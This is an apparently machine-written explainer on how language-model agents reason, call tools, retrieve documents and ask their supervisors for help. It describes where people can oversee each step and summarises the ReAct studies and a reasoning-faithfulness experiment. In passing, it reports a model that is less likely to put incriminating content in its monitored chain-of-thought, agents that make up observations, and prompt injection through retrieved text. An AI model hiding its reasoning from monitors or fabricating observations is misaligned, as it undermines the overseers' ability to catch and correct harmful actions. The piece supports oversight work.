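# How language-model agents reason, split tasks, use tools, retrieve documents and ask for help, and where people can oversee them

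## How a language-model agent works and where people can oversee it

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until it finishes the task or someone stops it. Companies use such agents to write and test software, search the web, answer customers and book travel. A chatbot can mislead the person who reads its answer, but an agent can also delete a database or spend money, so it matters whether people can see what it is about to do in time to stop it.

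The system includes both the model and the harness, the ordinary software that carries out the model's requests and returns the results. The agent works for a supervisor, a person or sometimes another agent, who can direct or stop it.

### Text, context and chain-of-thought

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and each has a number in the model's vocabulary. From the tokens so far, the model computes how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process. The model's context is all the text it can read at that moment, which consists of the developer's instructions, the supervisor's request and whatever the model has already written. The maximum length of the context is called the context window. This window must hold the output as well as the input, as Bolin (2026) points out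 in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's programming agent Codex.

A model can work through a problem in writing because everything it writes becomes part of what it reads next. To price a three-night trip, for example, it can write down the hotel total, then the fare, and then add the two numbers it has written. The reasoning text a model writes before an answer or an action is called chain-of-thought.

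Early models mostly needed a prompt to reason step by step. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces this prompting trick to a paper of May 2022. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did not need the trick, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to produce a chain-of-thought. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many outputs, and the training software adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reasoning models since late 2024 as products of a great deal of such training on problems whose solutions a program can check.

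This is now the normal way to build a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model it released in September, describes all of the company's reasoning models as trained this way. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, developers cannot turn off reasoning on its model Claude Fable 5.1, and a request that tries to do so returns an error.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says a model may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for reasoning. Developers can turn the effort up or down, but Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls that setting soft guidance and warns that some responses contain no reasoning. Someone reviewing a particular action may therefore find no reasoning that explains it.

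### The agent loop

One round of the loop runs as follows.

1. The harness puts together the context: the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools, the supervisor's request and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes its chain-of-thought, if it writes any.
3. The model then writes either a message to the supervisor, which ends the loop, or one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that the harness run a named function with given arguments.
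4. The harness reads the request, checks whether it may run it, and runs it.
5. The harness adds the result, known as the observation, to the context.
6. The model reads the longer context and the next round begins.

The alternation of reasoning and action goes back to ReAct, a prompting method from 2022. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates it with an example in which a developer asks the agent to fix failing software tests. In the first round, the model calls a command that runs the tests, and the observation shows three failures. In the second, it reads the program and the test file. In the third, it edits the program and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth response reports the fix and contains no tool call, so the harness ends the job. The model chose each step after reading the result of the previous one, rather than following a sequence written in advance.

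The model keeps no memory of its own between rounds. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the Copilot programming agent, describes exactly one model call per round, and each call includes the full history. This helps oversight because the harness has to handle nearly everything the model reads, so it can keep a copy.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of research on reasoning in agents, put the model's part of a round into a formula:

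π(zₜ, aₜ | hₜ) = π_reason(zₜ | hₜ) · π_exec(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Here hₜ is the history at round t, which includes every observation so far and all earlier reasoning and actions. The model produces a thought zₜ with a probability that depends on the history, then an action aₜ with a probability that depends on both the history and the thought. The thought is therefore an input to the action, but the formula doesn't show that it influences the action. The probability of any pair of events can be split into two factors this way, even for a model that would have taken the same action whatever it had written. Experiments are needed to determine how far the written reasoning reflects what produced the action, a property researchers call faithfulness.

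Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make mistakes. Huyen, in an essay adapted from the book *AI Engineering* (2025), calculates that a model with 95% accuracy per step completes ten steps without a mistake about 60% of the time, and a hundred steps 0.6% of the time. These figures don't account for mistakes the agent can correct. In the repair job, for example, a bad edit would have shown up in the next test run, and the model could have tried again. The figures are a better guide to mistakes that trigger no error message, such as a misread instruction, and to actions that nobody can undo.

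The context also fills up as each tool call and result adds text, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls before it reports back. When the window is nearly full, the harness performs context compaction, replacing the long context with a summary so that work can continue. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. A supervisor who wrote "nothing non-refundable" at the start of a long job cannot be sure that the instruction is still in the context at the end. In Codex, the user also cannot read all of the replacement, because it includes an encrypted item that carries over the model's understanding of the conversation.

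### A trip under a travel policy

In an invented example, an employee asks a booking agent to arrange a flight and a hotel for a conference in Lisbon from 9 to 12 March, within the company's travel policy. The harness gives the model tools for keeping a plan, searching the policy, finding and booking flights and hotels, and asking the employee questions.

The model reasons that the job has several parts and that the policy probably limits each of them, so the limits come first. It splits the task by writing a plan:

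```
update_plan
{"steps": ["find the policy limits", "choose a hotel",
           "choose a flight", "book both"]}
```

The harness stores the plan, displays it to the employee and returns a confirmation. In the next round the model looks something up:

```
search_policy
{"query": "hotel price limit Lisbon"}
```

The harness searches the company's documents and returns a passage. Hotels in Lisbon may cost up to €180 a night, or up to €220 at a conference venue if the traveller's manager agrees. The model then searches for rooms:

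```
find_hotels
{"city": "Lisbon", "check_in": "2027-03-09", "check_out": "2027-03-12"}
```

The observation lists the conference hotel at €205 a night and another at €140, forty minutes away by tram. The model reasons that the conference hotel breaks the ordinary limit but fits the exception, and that nothing in its context settles whether the manager has agreed. It asks:

```
ask_supervisor
{"question": "The conference hotel costs €205 a night and needs your
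              manager's agreement. Which hotel should I book?",
 "options": ["Conference hotel, my manager agrees", "The €140 hotel"]}
```

The harness shows the question on the employee's screen and waits. The employee picks the cheaper hotel, and the model calls `book_hotel` only after that answer enters the context as an observation.

The same agent could have made a mistake at several of these points without any visible sign. A different search query might have returned the €220 figure without its condition. Or the model might have reasoned that the conference hotel was obviously acceptable and booked it. In either case, the employee would still have received an ordinary confirmation.

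### Four moves in one technical form

The booking agent split a task, called a tool, retrieved a passage and asked a question. Each time, the model emitted text and the harness acted on it. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The format of tool calls hardly differs between companies. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, each call has a name, arguments in JSON (a standard notation for labelled data) and an identifier. The harness repeats the identifier on the result so that the model can match the result to the call.

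A subtask is a part of a task that the agent splits off to do separately. The booking agent's plan was a list of subtasks, and Codex has a tool for planning. An agent can also hand a subtask to a subagent, which is a separate run of a model. In Anthropic's harness, the agent does this with a tool call that has the subtask in its arguments. The subagent starts with a fresh context that doesn't include the first agent's conversation, and it returns only its final response. If the booking agent had used a subagent to find the flight, the subagent might have returned only which flight to take, with no information about the others it considered.

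Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to the model before it answers. The collection is often stored in a vector database, which finds passages by comparing lists of numbers that represent their meaning. In the simplest version, the harness searches once using the user's question, and the model doesn't control the search. An agent writes its own query and can search again if the results are poor. Researchers have also trained models such as Search-R1 to decide when to search. Huyen counts text search as a tool.

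A supervisor query is a step in which the agent stops and asks the supervisor for information or a decision. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* documents a tool for this, AskUserQuestion, which takes questions and multiple-choice answers as arguments. Execution pauses until the person replies, however long that takes. An agent can also ask without a tool. Bolin notes that Codex may end its turn with a question to the user.

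Because all four moves take the same form, one check between the model and its tools can cover them all. Developers can also remove the agent's ability to ask questions, just as they can remove any other tool. Anthropic's harness has a mode for unattended runs that never prompts anyone and refuses AskUserQuestion even if the developer has allowed it. The agent also can't ask questions if the developer writes a short list of permitted tools and forgets to include AskUserQuestion. In either case, the booking agent would have had to guess about the manager or end the job without an answer.

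### Seeing a step and stopping it

An oversight point is a moment when a person, a program with fixed rules or a second model can see, stop or correct a step by the agent. The table lists what overseers can inspect around each move when the developer's own harness runs the tools and keeps a log.

| Move | Before it | During it | After it | Where someone can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task | The reasoning; the plan, or the instructions for a subagent | The subagent's own tool calls | The subagent's final response; the log of its steps | Before work on the plan begins, and at each call by the subagent |
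| Calling a tool | The reasoning; the tool's name and the arguments | Partial output, if the tool shows any | The result; the changed file or account; the log | Before the harness runs the call |
| Retrieving a passage | The reasoning; the search query | Little, since a search is usually over in moments | The returned passages; the log of queries | Before the search, or before the harness passes the text to the model |
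| Asking the supervisor | The reasoning; the question and the options | The pause | The answer; whether the next actions follow it | At the pause, until the supervisor answers |

Whether people can stop a tool call or only observe it depends largely on who runs the tool. When the developer's harness runs it, the harness receives the request before the tool is executed. The harness can then apply a rule, show a permission prompt that asks a person to approve the call, or correct the call. According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer can change the arguments before execution, and the model receives the result without being told of the change. If the call is refused, the model receives the refusal as an observation. Anthropic says that the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A refusal therefore stops only one step, and the model may attempt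 the same thing again in the next round.

Other tools run on the model provider's servers. Anthropic runs web search and some code execution this way, and the work is usually complete before the developer's application receives any report of it. The application can then read the query and results but can no longer prevent the search. There are exceptions, such as when the server pauses after too many rounds. Restrictions can have similar gaps. The Codex sandbox limits the files and network connections that a command can reach, but it covers only Codex's own command tool. Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

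People oversee the chain-of-thought mostly by reading it, and those outside the provider have limited access. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning, though developers can request a summary. Anthropic also returns a summary at most, and many of its models return no reasoning text by default. Even the short progress notes that Claude Fable 5.1 writes between tool calls come back empty under the default setting, which Anthropic tells developers can leave users seeing nothing for several minutes. Providers can see more. Astra's system card reports that OpenAI monitors whole runs of the model, including the chain-of-thought, and that when OpenAI's own staff use it, the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain-of-thought, so even OpenAI can learn less from reading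 it.

A plan is easier to stop because the agent hasn't acted yet. Huyen recommends that developers separate planning from execution and run only plans that have passed a check. A simple check can reject any plan that needs a tool the agent lacks or has more than a set number of steps. A second model or a person can judge the rest. The employee in the example could have struck "book both" from the list and made the bookings herself. But the agent can depart from an approved plan, because the model chooses again in every round. Unless the harness compares each call with the approved plan, an agent with a sensible plan can still make a bad booking.

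People can review an agent's log after it acts, but the value of that review depends on what kind of action it took. Huyen distinguishes read-only actions, which only gather information, from write actions, which change something. If the agent runs a clumsy policy search, someone can notice it in the log the next day, and the only loss is time. Reviewing the log the next day can't prevent a mistaken bank transfer. For risky operations such as changing a database, Huyen suggests requiring explicit human approval first. Read-only actions can also lead to harm, because a retrieved document may contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The place to prevent the damage is then the write action that follows.

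Some stops don't require anyone to watch the agent. Anthropic's harness lets a developer cap the number of rounds or the money spent, subagents included, though by default it sets no limit on either. A cap stops the agent whatever it is doing at the time. In the repair job, a limit of two rounds would have ended the run before the edit. The booking agent might stop after paying for a flight but before booking a hotel.

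## ReAct, the prompt that made models reason between actions

In 2022 researchers mostly treated reasoning and acting as separate abilities of language models. A model using only chain-of-thought prompting could not look anything up, so a false fact early in its reasoning could carry through to the answer. Other systems acted without written reasoning. OpenAI's WebGPT, for example, browsed the web to answer questions but had no explicit step for reasoning about what it found.

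Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) combined reasoning and acting in a prompting method they called *ReAct*. They trained no new model for their main experiments. They wrote out a handful of tasks as a person might solve them, with thoughts, actions and results in sequence, and put these examples before a new task. PaLM-540B, then Google's largest language model, continued the text in the same pattern.

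### A thought as an action

At step t, an agent's context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) holds every observation o and action a so far. The agent picks its next action aₜ from a set A with probability π(aₜ | cₜ). In a household game, A contains moves such as opening the fridge. Choosing well is hard when the right move depends on a long inference from the context, because the agent has to make that inference without writing any of it down.

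ReAct enlarges the set of actions:

Â = A ∪ L

Here L is everything that can be put into language. When the model picks an element of L, it has written a thought. A thought does nothing to the outside world and brings back no observation. Its only effect is to lengthen the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

The next choice depends on the thought and everything before it. Because thoughts and ordinary actions belong to one set, the model can also choose when to think. The set of possible thoughts, L, is unlimited and therefore hard to learn from scratch, so Yao and colleagues used a large model that could already write sensible English.

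ReAct used two formats for the examples in its prompts. For answering questions, which mostly requires reasoning, the examples had a thought before every action. For games and shopping, which can take dozens of actions, the examples had thoughts only at important moments, and the model decided where to put its own.

### Five thoughts about one question

HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The agent had three actions. `search` returned the first five sentences of the page with a given name, or a list of similar names if no such page existed. `lookup` found the next sentence on the page that contained a given string, and `finish` submitted an answer. Much better search tools existed, but Yao and colleagues wanted the model to find facts by reasoning about where to look.

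The trace below, with its thoughts and observations shortened, answers a question about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building: what is the elevation range of the area that its eastern sector extends into? The trace is one of the six examples that the researchers wrote for the prompt to show the model the pattern to imitate.

| | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orogeny, then the area its eastern sector reaches, then that area's elevation | `search[Colorado orogeny]` | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
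| 2 | The passage doesn't mention the eastern sector, so look for that phrase | `lookup[eastern sector]` | The sector extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | The area is the High Plains, so find its elevation | `search[High Plains]` | The name refers to two different regions |
| 4 | Search for the one in the United States instead | `search[High Plains (United States)]` | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
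| 5 | This is the range, so it is the answer | `finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | |

In Thought 1, the model splits the question into three parts, each of which needs the result of the one before. In Thoughts 2 to 4, it chooses searches. One responds to a gap in the passage, one uses a newly found name, and one recovers from an ambiguous name. In Thought 5, the model decides to stop, and nothing outside it checks that the evidence is sufficient.

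PaLM sometimes stopped searching and answered from bad evidence. When asked whether the board game San Marco or the board game About Time came out first, it found a district of Venice and a 2013 film instead, and concluded that San Marco came first. This matched the answer key, so the run counted as a success, and the mistake is visible only in the model's thoughts.

### Reasoning alone, acting alone, and both

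Yao and colleagues made their comparison prompts by deleting parts of the same worked examples. They removed the actions and observations to get a reasoning-only prompt, and removed the thoughts to get an acting-only prompt.

The four tests were HotpotQA; FEVER, in which the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it; ALFWorld, a text game about household chores; and WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real product listings. Each figure is the percentage of tasks that PaLM got right, except in the last row, which shows results for systems that other researchers had trained for each test.

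| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 | | |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Best mixture of ReAct and reasoning alone | 35.1 | 64.6 | | |
| Specially trained systems | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning alone. It did better on FEVER, where a claim can be wrong in one detail that a search would settle. For example, one claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010. With ReAct, the model looked up the film, found that its date was 2007 and rejected the claim, while with reasoning alone it accepted the claim.

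The prompts that combined ReAct with chain-of-thought did best. In one, the software ran ReAct first and, if it gave no answer within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER, took the majority answer from 21 separate chains-of-thought. In the other, the software took the vote first and turned to ReAct when no answer got at least half the votes. The first worked better on HotpotQA and the second on FEVER. Both scored far below the specially trained systems.

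Thoughts made a much larger difference on ALFWorld. The researchers tried six prompts for each type of chore, with two worked examples in each prompt, and tested them on 134 new games. The best ReAct prompts solved 71% of the games and the worst solved 48%, which was still more than the best prompts without thoughts. By comparison, the specially trained system had learned from 100,000 expert games for each type of chore.

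In one game the task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. The agent without thoughts picked up the knife and tried to clean it before going to the sink. The game reported that nothing happened, and the agent repeated the same few commands until the run ended. The ReAct agent wrote that it had the knife and now needed to go to the sink, then went there.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered. They rewrote the examples so that the thoughts only restated the goal and the current subgoal, without reasoning about where objects might be or what to do next. The best score fell from 71% to 53%. On the knife task, the agent using these examples wrote that it needed to find a clean knife, took a dirty one, put it on the counter and then kept trying to put it there again.

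On WebShop, the ReAct agent bought a product that met every requirement in 40% of 500 tasks, compared with 59.6% for expert humans. The agent without thoughts succeeded in 30.1%, about the same as the trained systems.

### Why ReAct failed on questions

To find out what went wrong on HotpotQA, the researchers read 100 runs from ReAct and 100 from reasoning alone, half of each with right answers and half with wrong ones. They found that invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the wrong answers with reasoning alone and none with ReAct. Some right answers also relied on such inventions, 14% of them with reasoning alone and 6% with ReAct.

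Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% when the model reasoned without acting. The model often got stuck in a loop, repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected this happened because the model always picked the most likely next token. Another 23% of the failures came after searches returned nothing useful and the model had trouble finding a new approach. In the remaining 29%, the answer was right but didn't match the wording of the answer key.

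So looking things up nearly removed one kind of mistake and added others. This is a good trade for someone watching the agent, because the new mistakes are easier to spot than an invented fact, which looks like any other sentence. A loop or an empty search is easy to see in a log, and a rule in the harness could catch a repeated action.

### Did the thoughts do the work?

ReAct spread quickly, and many developers adopted both its format and its explanation that the agent does better because it reasons between actions. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested that explanation on ALFWorld. They kept the game and the original prompts and changed one feature of the worked examples at a time.

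The researchers varied the position and content of the thoughts. In one version, they gathered all the thoughts of an example into one block before the first action. In a placebo version, they replaced each thought with a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step, which contains no information about the chore.

The last group of changes made the examples less like the new task. ALFWorld has six types of chore, and the original prompts always showed two examples of the same type as the new task. The researchers replaced these with examples of a different type. In another version, they kept the type but swapped 36 names for synonyms, so that a spray bottle became an aerosol bottle and a cabinet a cupboard.

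A year later, the same three researchers published an extended version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), which added a prompt with no thoughts. The table gives the extended version's results as percentages of ALFWorld tasks solved.

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | All thoughts first | Placebo thoughts | Synonyms in examples | Examples of another chore |
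|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 47.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 6.6 |

Every model's score fell to single digits when the examples showed a different chore. The three OpenAI models did better with all the thoughts at the start than with ReAct. Bhambri and colleagues concluded that ReAct succeeded because the model imitated examples that closely matched the task, not because it reasoned between actions.

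The evidence that the match matters is strong, although one of the manipulations also changed which of the game's commands the examples taught. An agent that has to heat something after seeing only examples of putting things down may fail because it has never seen the command for heating. Two other tests are harder to explain this way. In one, GPT-3.5 Instruct saw examples of putting one object somewhere and then had to put two objects there, which needs no new command. It succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 52% when the examples matched. In the other, it had to put an object somewhere after seeing examples of heating, which also involves putting, and its success rate fell from 18% to zero.

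The evidence that thoughts contribute nothing is weaker. In the 2022 comparison, the prompts with and without thoughts used the same worked examples. The examples' close match with the task can explain why both prompts worked, but not why the one with thoughts scored 26 points higher. The "no thoughts" column is a more direct test, and its results are mixed. Two models did better without thoughts and two did better with them. Placebo thoughts made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they cut Claude 3 Opus's score from 56.6% to 30%. That drop is large even for a test of only 60 tasks, and it suggests that Claude did use the content of its thoughts.

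The low scores may also reflect formatting. GPT-4o, a newer model, solved no ALFWorld tasks under any of the prompts because it added justifications to its commands, which the game couldn't parse. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more forgiving parser because they wanted to treat all models alike. On WebShop, where ReAct had reached 40% in 2022, every model scored below 9% with every prompt, so differences between the prompts are hard to detect.

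### The same test on reasoning models

With a ReAct prompt, GPT-4o did far better in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025), scoring 89% on ALFWorld and 82% on WebShop. The study compared ordinary language models with reasoning models. In one experiment, the researchers removed the "think" step from the prompt, so each model went straight to its actions. The figures below show the percentage of 55 tasks each model solved, first with the think step and then without it.

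| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (ordinary) | 83.6 → 76.4 | 70.9 → 78.2 | 27.3 → 30.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (ordinary) | 94.5 → 83.6 | 70.9 → 87.3 | 30.9 → 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 83.6 → 80.0 | 78.2 → 70.9 | 43.6 → 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 89.1 → 94.5 | 76.4 → 89.1 | 30.9 → 43.6 |

On ALFWorld, where the agent has to keep track of where things are and what it has done, the two ordinary models solved four and six fewer of the 55 tasks without the think step. DeepSeek-R1 solved two fewer and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved three more. On WebShop and HotpotQA, both ordinary models did better without the step. With so few tasks, most of these differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that reasoning models need a prompt to think between actions.

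Reasoning models learn to reason in training, so they still do it when the prompt no longer includes that step. Zhou and colleagues attribute the models' steady results to this reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that the prompted thought had become redundant for such models, not that they did well without reasoning.

A second experiment removed the worked examples. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o fell from 89% to 5% and Llama from 84% to 11%. The reasoning models fell much less, DeepSeek-R1 from 84% to 64% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 89% to 71%. This supports what Verma and colleagues had found about ordinary models and their examples, and suggests that training had begun to replace the examples for the reasoning models.

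However, Zhou and colleagues saw a new problem in reasoning models, which wrote out several future actions at once and made up the observations instead of waiting for real ones. An agent that does this loses ReAct's main benefit on HotpotQA, which was getting facts from outside the model.

### From a prompt to a trained habit

The 2022 paper had already tried a small version of what came next, training models to reason between actions. Yao and colleagues took 3,000 runs in which ReAct had reached the right answer and trained two smaller versions of PaLM to reproduce them. ReAct had been the worst of the four prompting methods on these models, which couldn't learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples, but after training it was the best. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model beat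 every prompting method on the full PaLM.

Search-R1 and other work on current agents have taken this much further, using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason, call a tool and read the result. Developers no longer have to write sample solutions for each type of task, which resolves the practical complaint in the brittleness studies. Because real results come from the harness, developers can also tell them from observations the model made up.

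### A statement of intent that people can read

Someone watching an agent that only acts might see it search for the High Plains and not know why. With ReAct, the observer first reads that the agent is trying to find the area's elevation. The observer can then check whether finding the elevation fits the task and whether the search is a sensible way to find it, and a harness could hold the action until someone has checked. Yao and colleagues also pointed out that a reader can tell which facts the model looked up and which came from its own knowledge.

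A person can change an agent's thoughts as well as read them. *ReAct* (Yao and Cao, 2022), a summary on Google's research blog, describes an ALFWorld game in which the agent had to fetch a keychain and failed because one of its thoughts contained a false statement. A person removed that statement and added hints to a later thought, and the agent then completed the task. The person edited two thoughts instead of typing dozens of commands. This was a single demonstration, and the researchers left systematic tests to others. None of the agents in the 2022 experiments could do real damage, because WebShop sold nothing and the Wikipedia tool couldn't edit pages. The experiments therefore don't show whether a person reading along would catch a harmful action in time.

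The agent also did not state its intent before every action. In the knife game, the ReAct agent wrote that it would check the likely places one by one, then made eleven moves before its next thought. An observer could compare each move with that general plan, but the agent gave no separate reason for any of them. In 2022, at least, whoever ran the prompt could read and rewrite every thought, because thoughts were ordinary output, unlike the hidden reasoning of many current models.

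Editing a thought helps only if the agent acts on it. Bhambri and colleagues found that the action right after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and about 80% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of those agents may have been trying to follow the thought but got the command wrong. To distinguish these cases from ones where the thought had no influence, researchers have to change the thought and see whether the action changes too.

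## An experiment on whether an agent acts on its written reasoning

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave an agent reasoning that a model had written for a slightly different situation and recorded whether the agent's next command changed. They used a small simulated file system, in which a program can compute the correct action at every step.

The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small models whose parameters anyone can download. This let the researchers read and replace the reasoning, which the providers of most leading models don't allow. Both models can reason before a command or answer directly, so the researchers could switch reasoning off without changing the model.

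### Files with changing locks

The file system holds three log files and report.txt. Each file is in the folder /logs or /archive, and each is locked or unlocked. The agent must move every unlocked log file to /archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. It has at most eight turns, with one command per turn.

The first observation lists the locked files. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The agent learns which file changed but not whether it is now locked.

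The agent can still work out the lock's current state from its last known state and the number of toggles since. The state has changed only if that number is odd. The agent can also use a turn to run `stat`, a command that reports whether a file is locked.

The table shows a real episode by Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. At the start, beta.log, gamma.log and report.txt were locked. Only alpha.log was unlocked, and it was already in the archive. The last two columns give the actual state of the locks after each turn, worked out by hand.

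| Turn | Command | Observation | beta.log | gamma.log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `cd /logs` | Now in /logs | locked | locked |
| 2 | `ls` | beta.log and gamma.log are here; toggle on gamma.log | locked | unlocked |
| 3 | `stat gamma.log` | Unlocked | locked | unlocked |
| 4 | `mv gamma.log` | Moved; toggle on beta.log | unlocked | unlocked |
| 5 | `stat beta.log` | Unlocked | unlocked | unlocked |
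| 6 | `mv beta.log` | Moved; toggle on beta.log | locked | unlocked |
| 7 | `stat beta.log` | Locked | locked | unlocked |
| 8 | `done` | | locked | unlocked |

The agent didn't need any of its three checks. gamma.log started locked and had been toggled once by turn 3, so it had to be unlocked. The same was true of beta.log by turn 5, and by turn 7 beta.log was already in the archive. report.txt started locked and no toggle affected it, so the agent could leave it alone. The agent completed the task without breaking any locks.

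If the agent had tried to move beta.log on turn 3, it would have broken the rule. The file system rejects such commands, so they do no damage, but the researchers count them. Their main measure is the violation rate:

V = commands aimed at locked files / eligible attempts

An eligible attempt is a command to move or delete a file that is still in /logs. The episode above had two eligible attempts and no violations. With the bad move on turn 3, it would have had one violation in three attempts, a rate of 33%.

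### Writing new reasoning and keeping the old

Reasoning might help because the model works out the locks just before it acts, or because its earlier reasoning stays in the context as a set of notes. To separate these effects, Mouseli and Moayedi varied whether the agent reasoned before each command and how much of its earlier text they kept. They always kept the observations and the executed commands, so the agent never lost the evidence it needed. They defined the two effects as follows:

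Effect of generating reasoning = V(no reasoning) − V(reasoning, deleted after each turn)

Effect of retaining reasoning = V(reasoning, deleted after each turn) − V(reasoning, all kept)

The table gives violation rates as percentages. The "notes" are the short replies that the agent wrote with its commands, outside the reasoning itself.

| Reasoning before each command | Earlier text kept | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, sixteen turns |
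|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands only | 22.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| Yes | Commands only | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Yes | Commands and notes | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Yes | Everything | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

For Qwen3-8B, generating reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Retaining it lowered the rate by another 0.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Generating reasoning also had the larger effect for Qwen3.5-9B, about 10 points compared with about 1 point for retaining it, though this comparison is less certain.

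Qwen3-8B completed about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so avoiding the task doesn't explain its lower violation rate with reasoning. Without reasoning, it broke more locks even though it used `stat` almost twice as often. Some of these violations involved files whose locks had never changed, so the first observation already showed the correct value. The model broke the rule in 12.8% of its attempts at such files without reasoning, and in at most 0.4% with it. Besides helping the model count toggles, reasoning seems to have helped it apply the rule to facts it already had.

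Old reasoning was more useful in longer episodes. In episodes with sixteen turns and seven toggles, keeping all the old reasoning lowered the violation rate by 2.8 points, even though the agent also produced new reasoning. Keeping only the notes made no clear difference.

Old reasoning also helped when the agent did no new reasoning. In a test on 400 saved decisions per model, including the old reasoning reduced violations from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of this improvement came from the agent doing less. With old reasoning alone, Qwen3.5-9B safely moved log files 24 times, compared with 67 times when it reasoned afresh without the old text.

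### When an old note becomes wrong

A note records only whether a file was locked when the agent wrote it. The researchers chose histories in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and nothing had changed that since. They made two versions of each history, one with no new event and one in which the latest observation announced that the file's lock had been toggled. The toggle locked the file, so any attempt to move it broke the rule.

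The table shows the number of histories, out of 75, in which the agent tried to move the file. The count without the toggle comes first, followed by the count with it. The agent's notes were in the context in every case.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No new reasoning | 36 → 31 | 33 → 17 |
| New reasoning | 52 → 21 | 40 → 1 |

Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B hardly reacted to the announcement. Its notes made it more likely to try to move the newly locked file, which it tried in only 10 cases without them. Both models reacted much more strongly with new reasoning.

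Qwen3-8B still made 21 mistakes when it reasoned, and one of the researchers read the reasoning behind each. In every case, the same file had been toggled at least once earlier, and the model wrongly concluded that it was now unlocked. In eleven cases it even wrote that the file had been toggled "again". A person with the event history could have caught these mistakes before the command ran.

The researchers then labelled each announcement with the command it followed and told the agent that each line was a separate event. In a rerun, these changes cut unsafe moves from 26 to 13 out of 75. The labels had no clear effect on the agent that didn't reason, so they seem to have helped the model count correctly.

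### Filler, borrowed reasoning and a correct table

A model performs more computation when it produces more tokens, whatever the tokens are, so the benefit of reasoning could in principle come from that extra computation. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this on 400 saved decision points per model, changing only the text just before the command.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts |
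|---|---|---|
| None | 21 / 43 (49%) | 21 / 52 (40%) |
| As many dots as the model's own reasoning had tokens | 27 / 58 (47%) | 21 / 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 / 28 (82%) | 10 / 25 (40%) |
| A correct table of locks and locations | 32 / 101 (32%) | 20 / 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 (6%) | 2 / 46 (4%) |

These rates can't be compared with those for whole episodes, because the models completed single decisions taken from reasoning agents' runs. Within the table, the dots made almost no difference, so length alone doesn't explain the benefit. Fluent reasoning about the wrong episode didn't help either.

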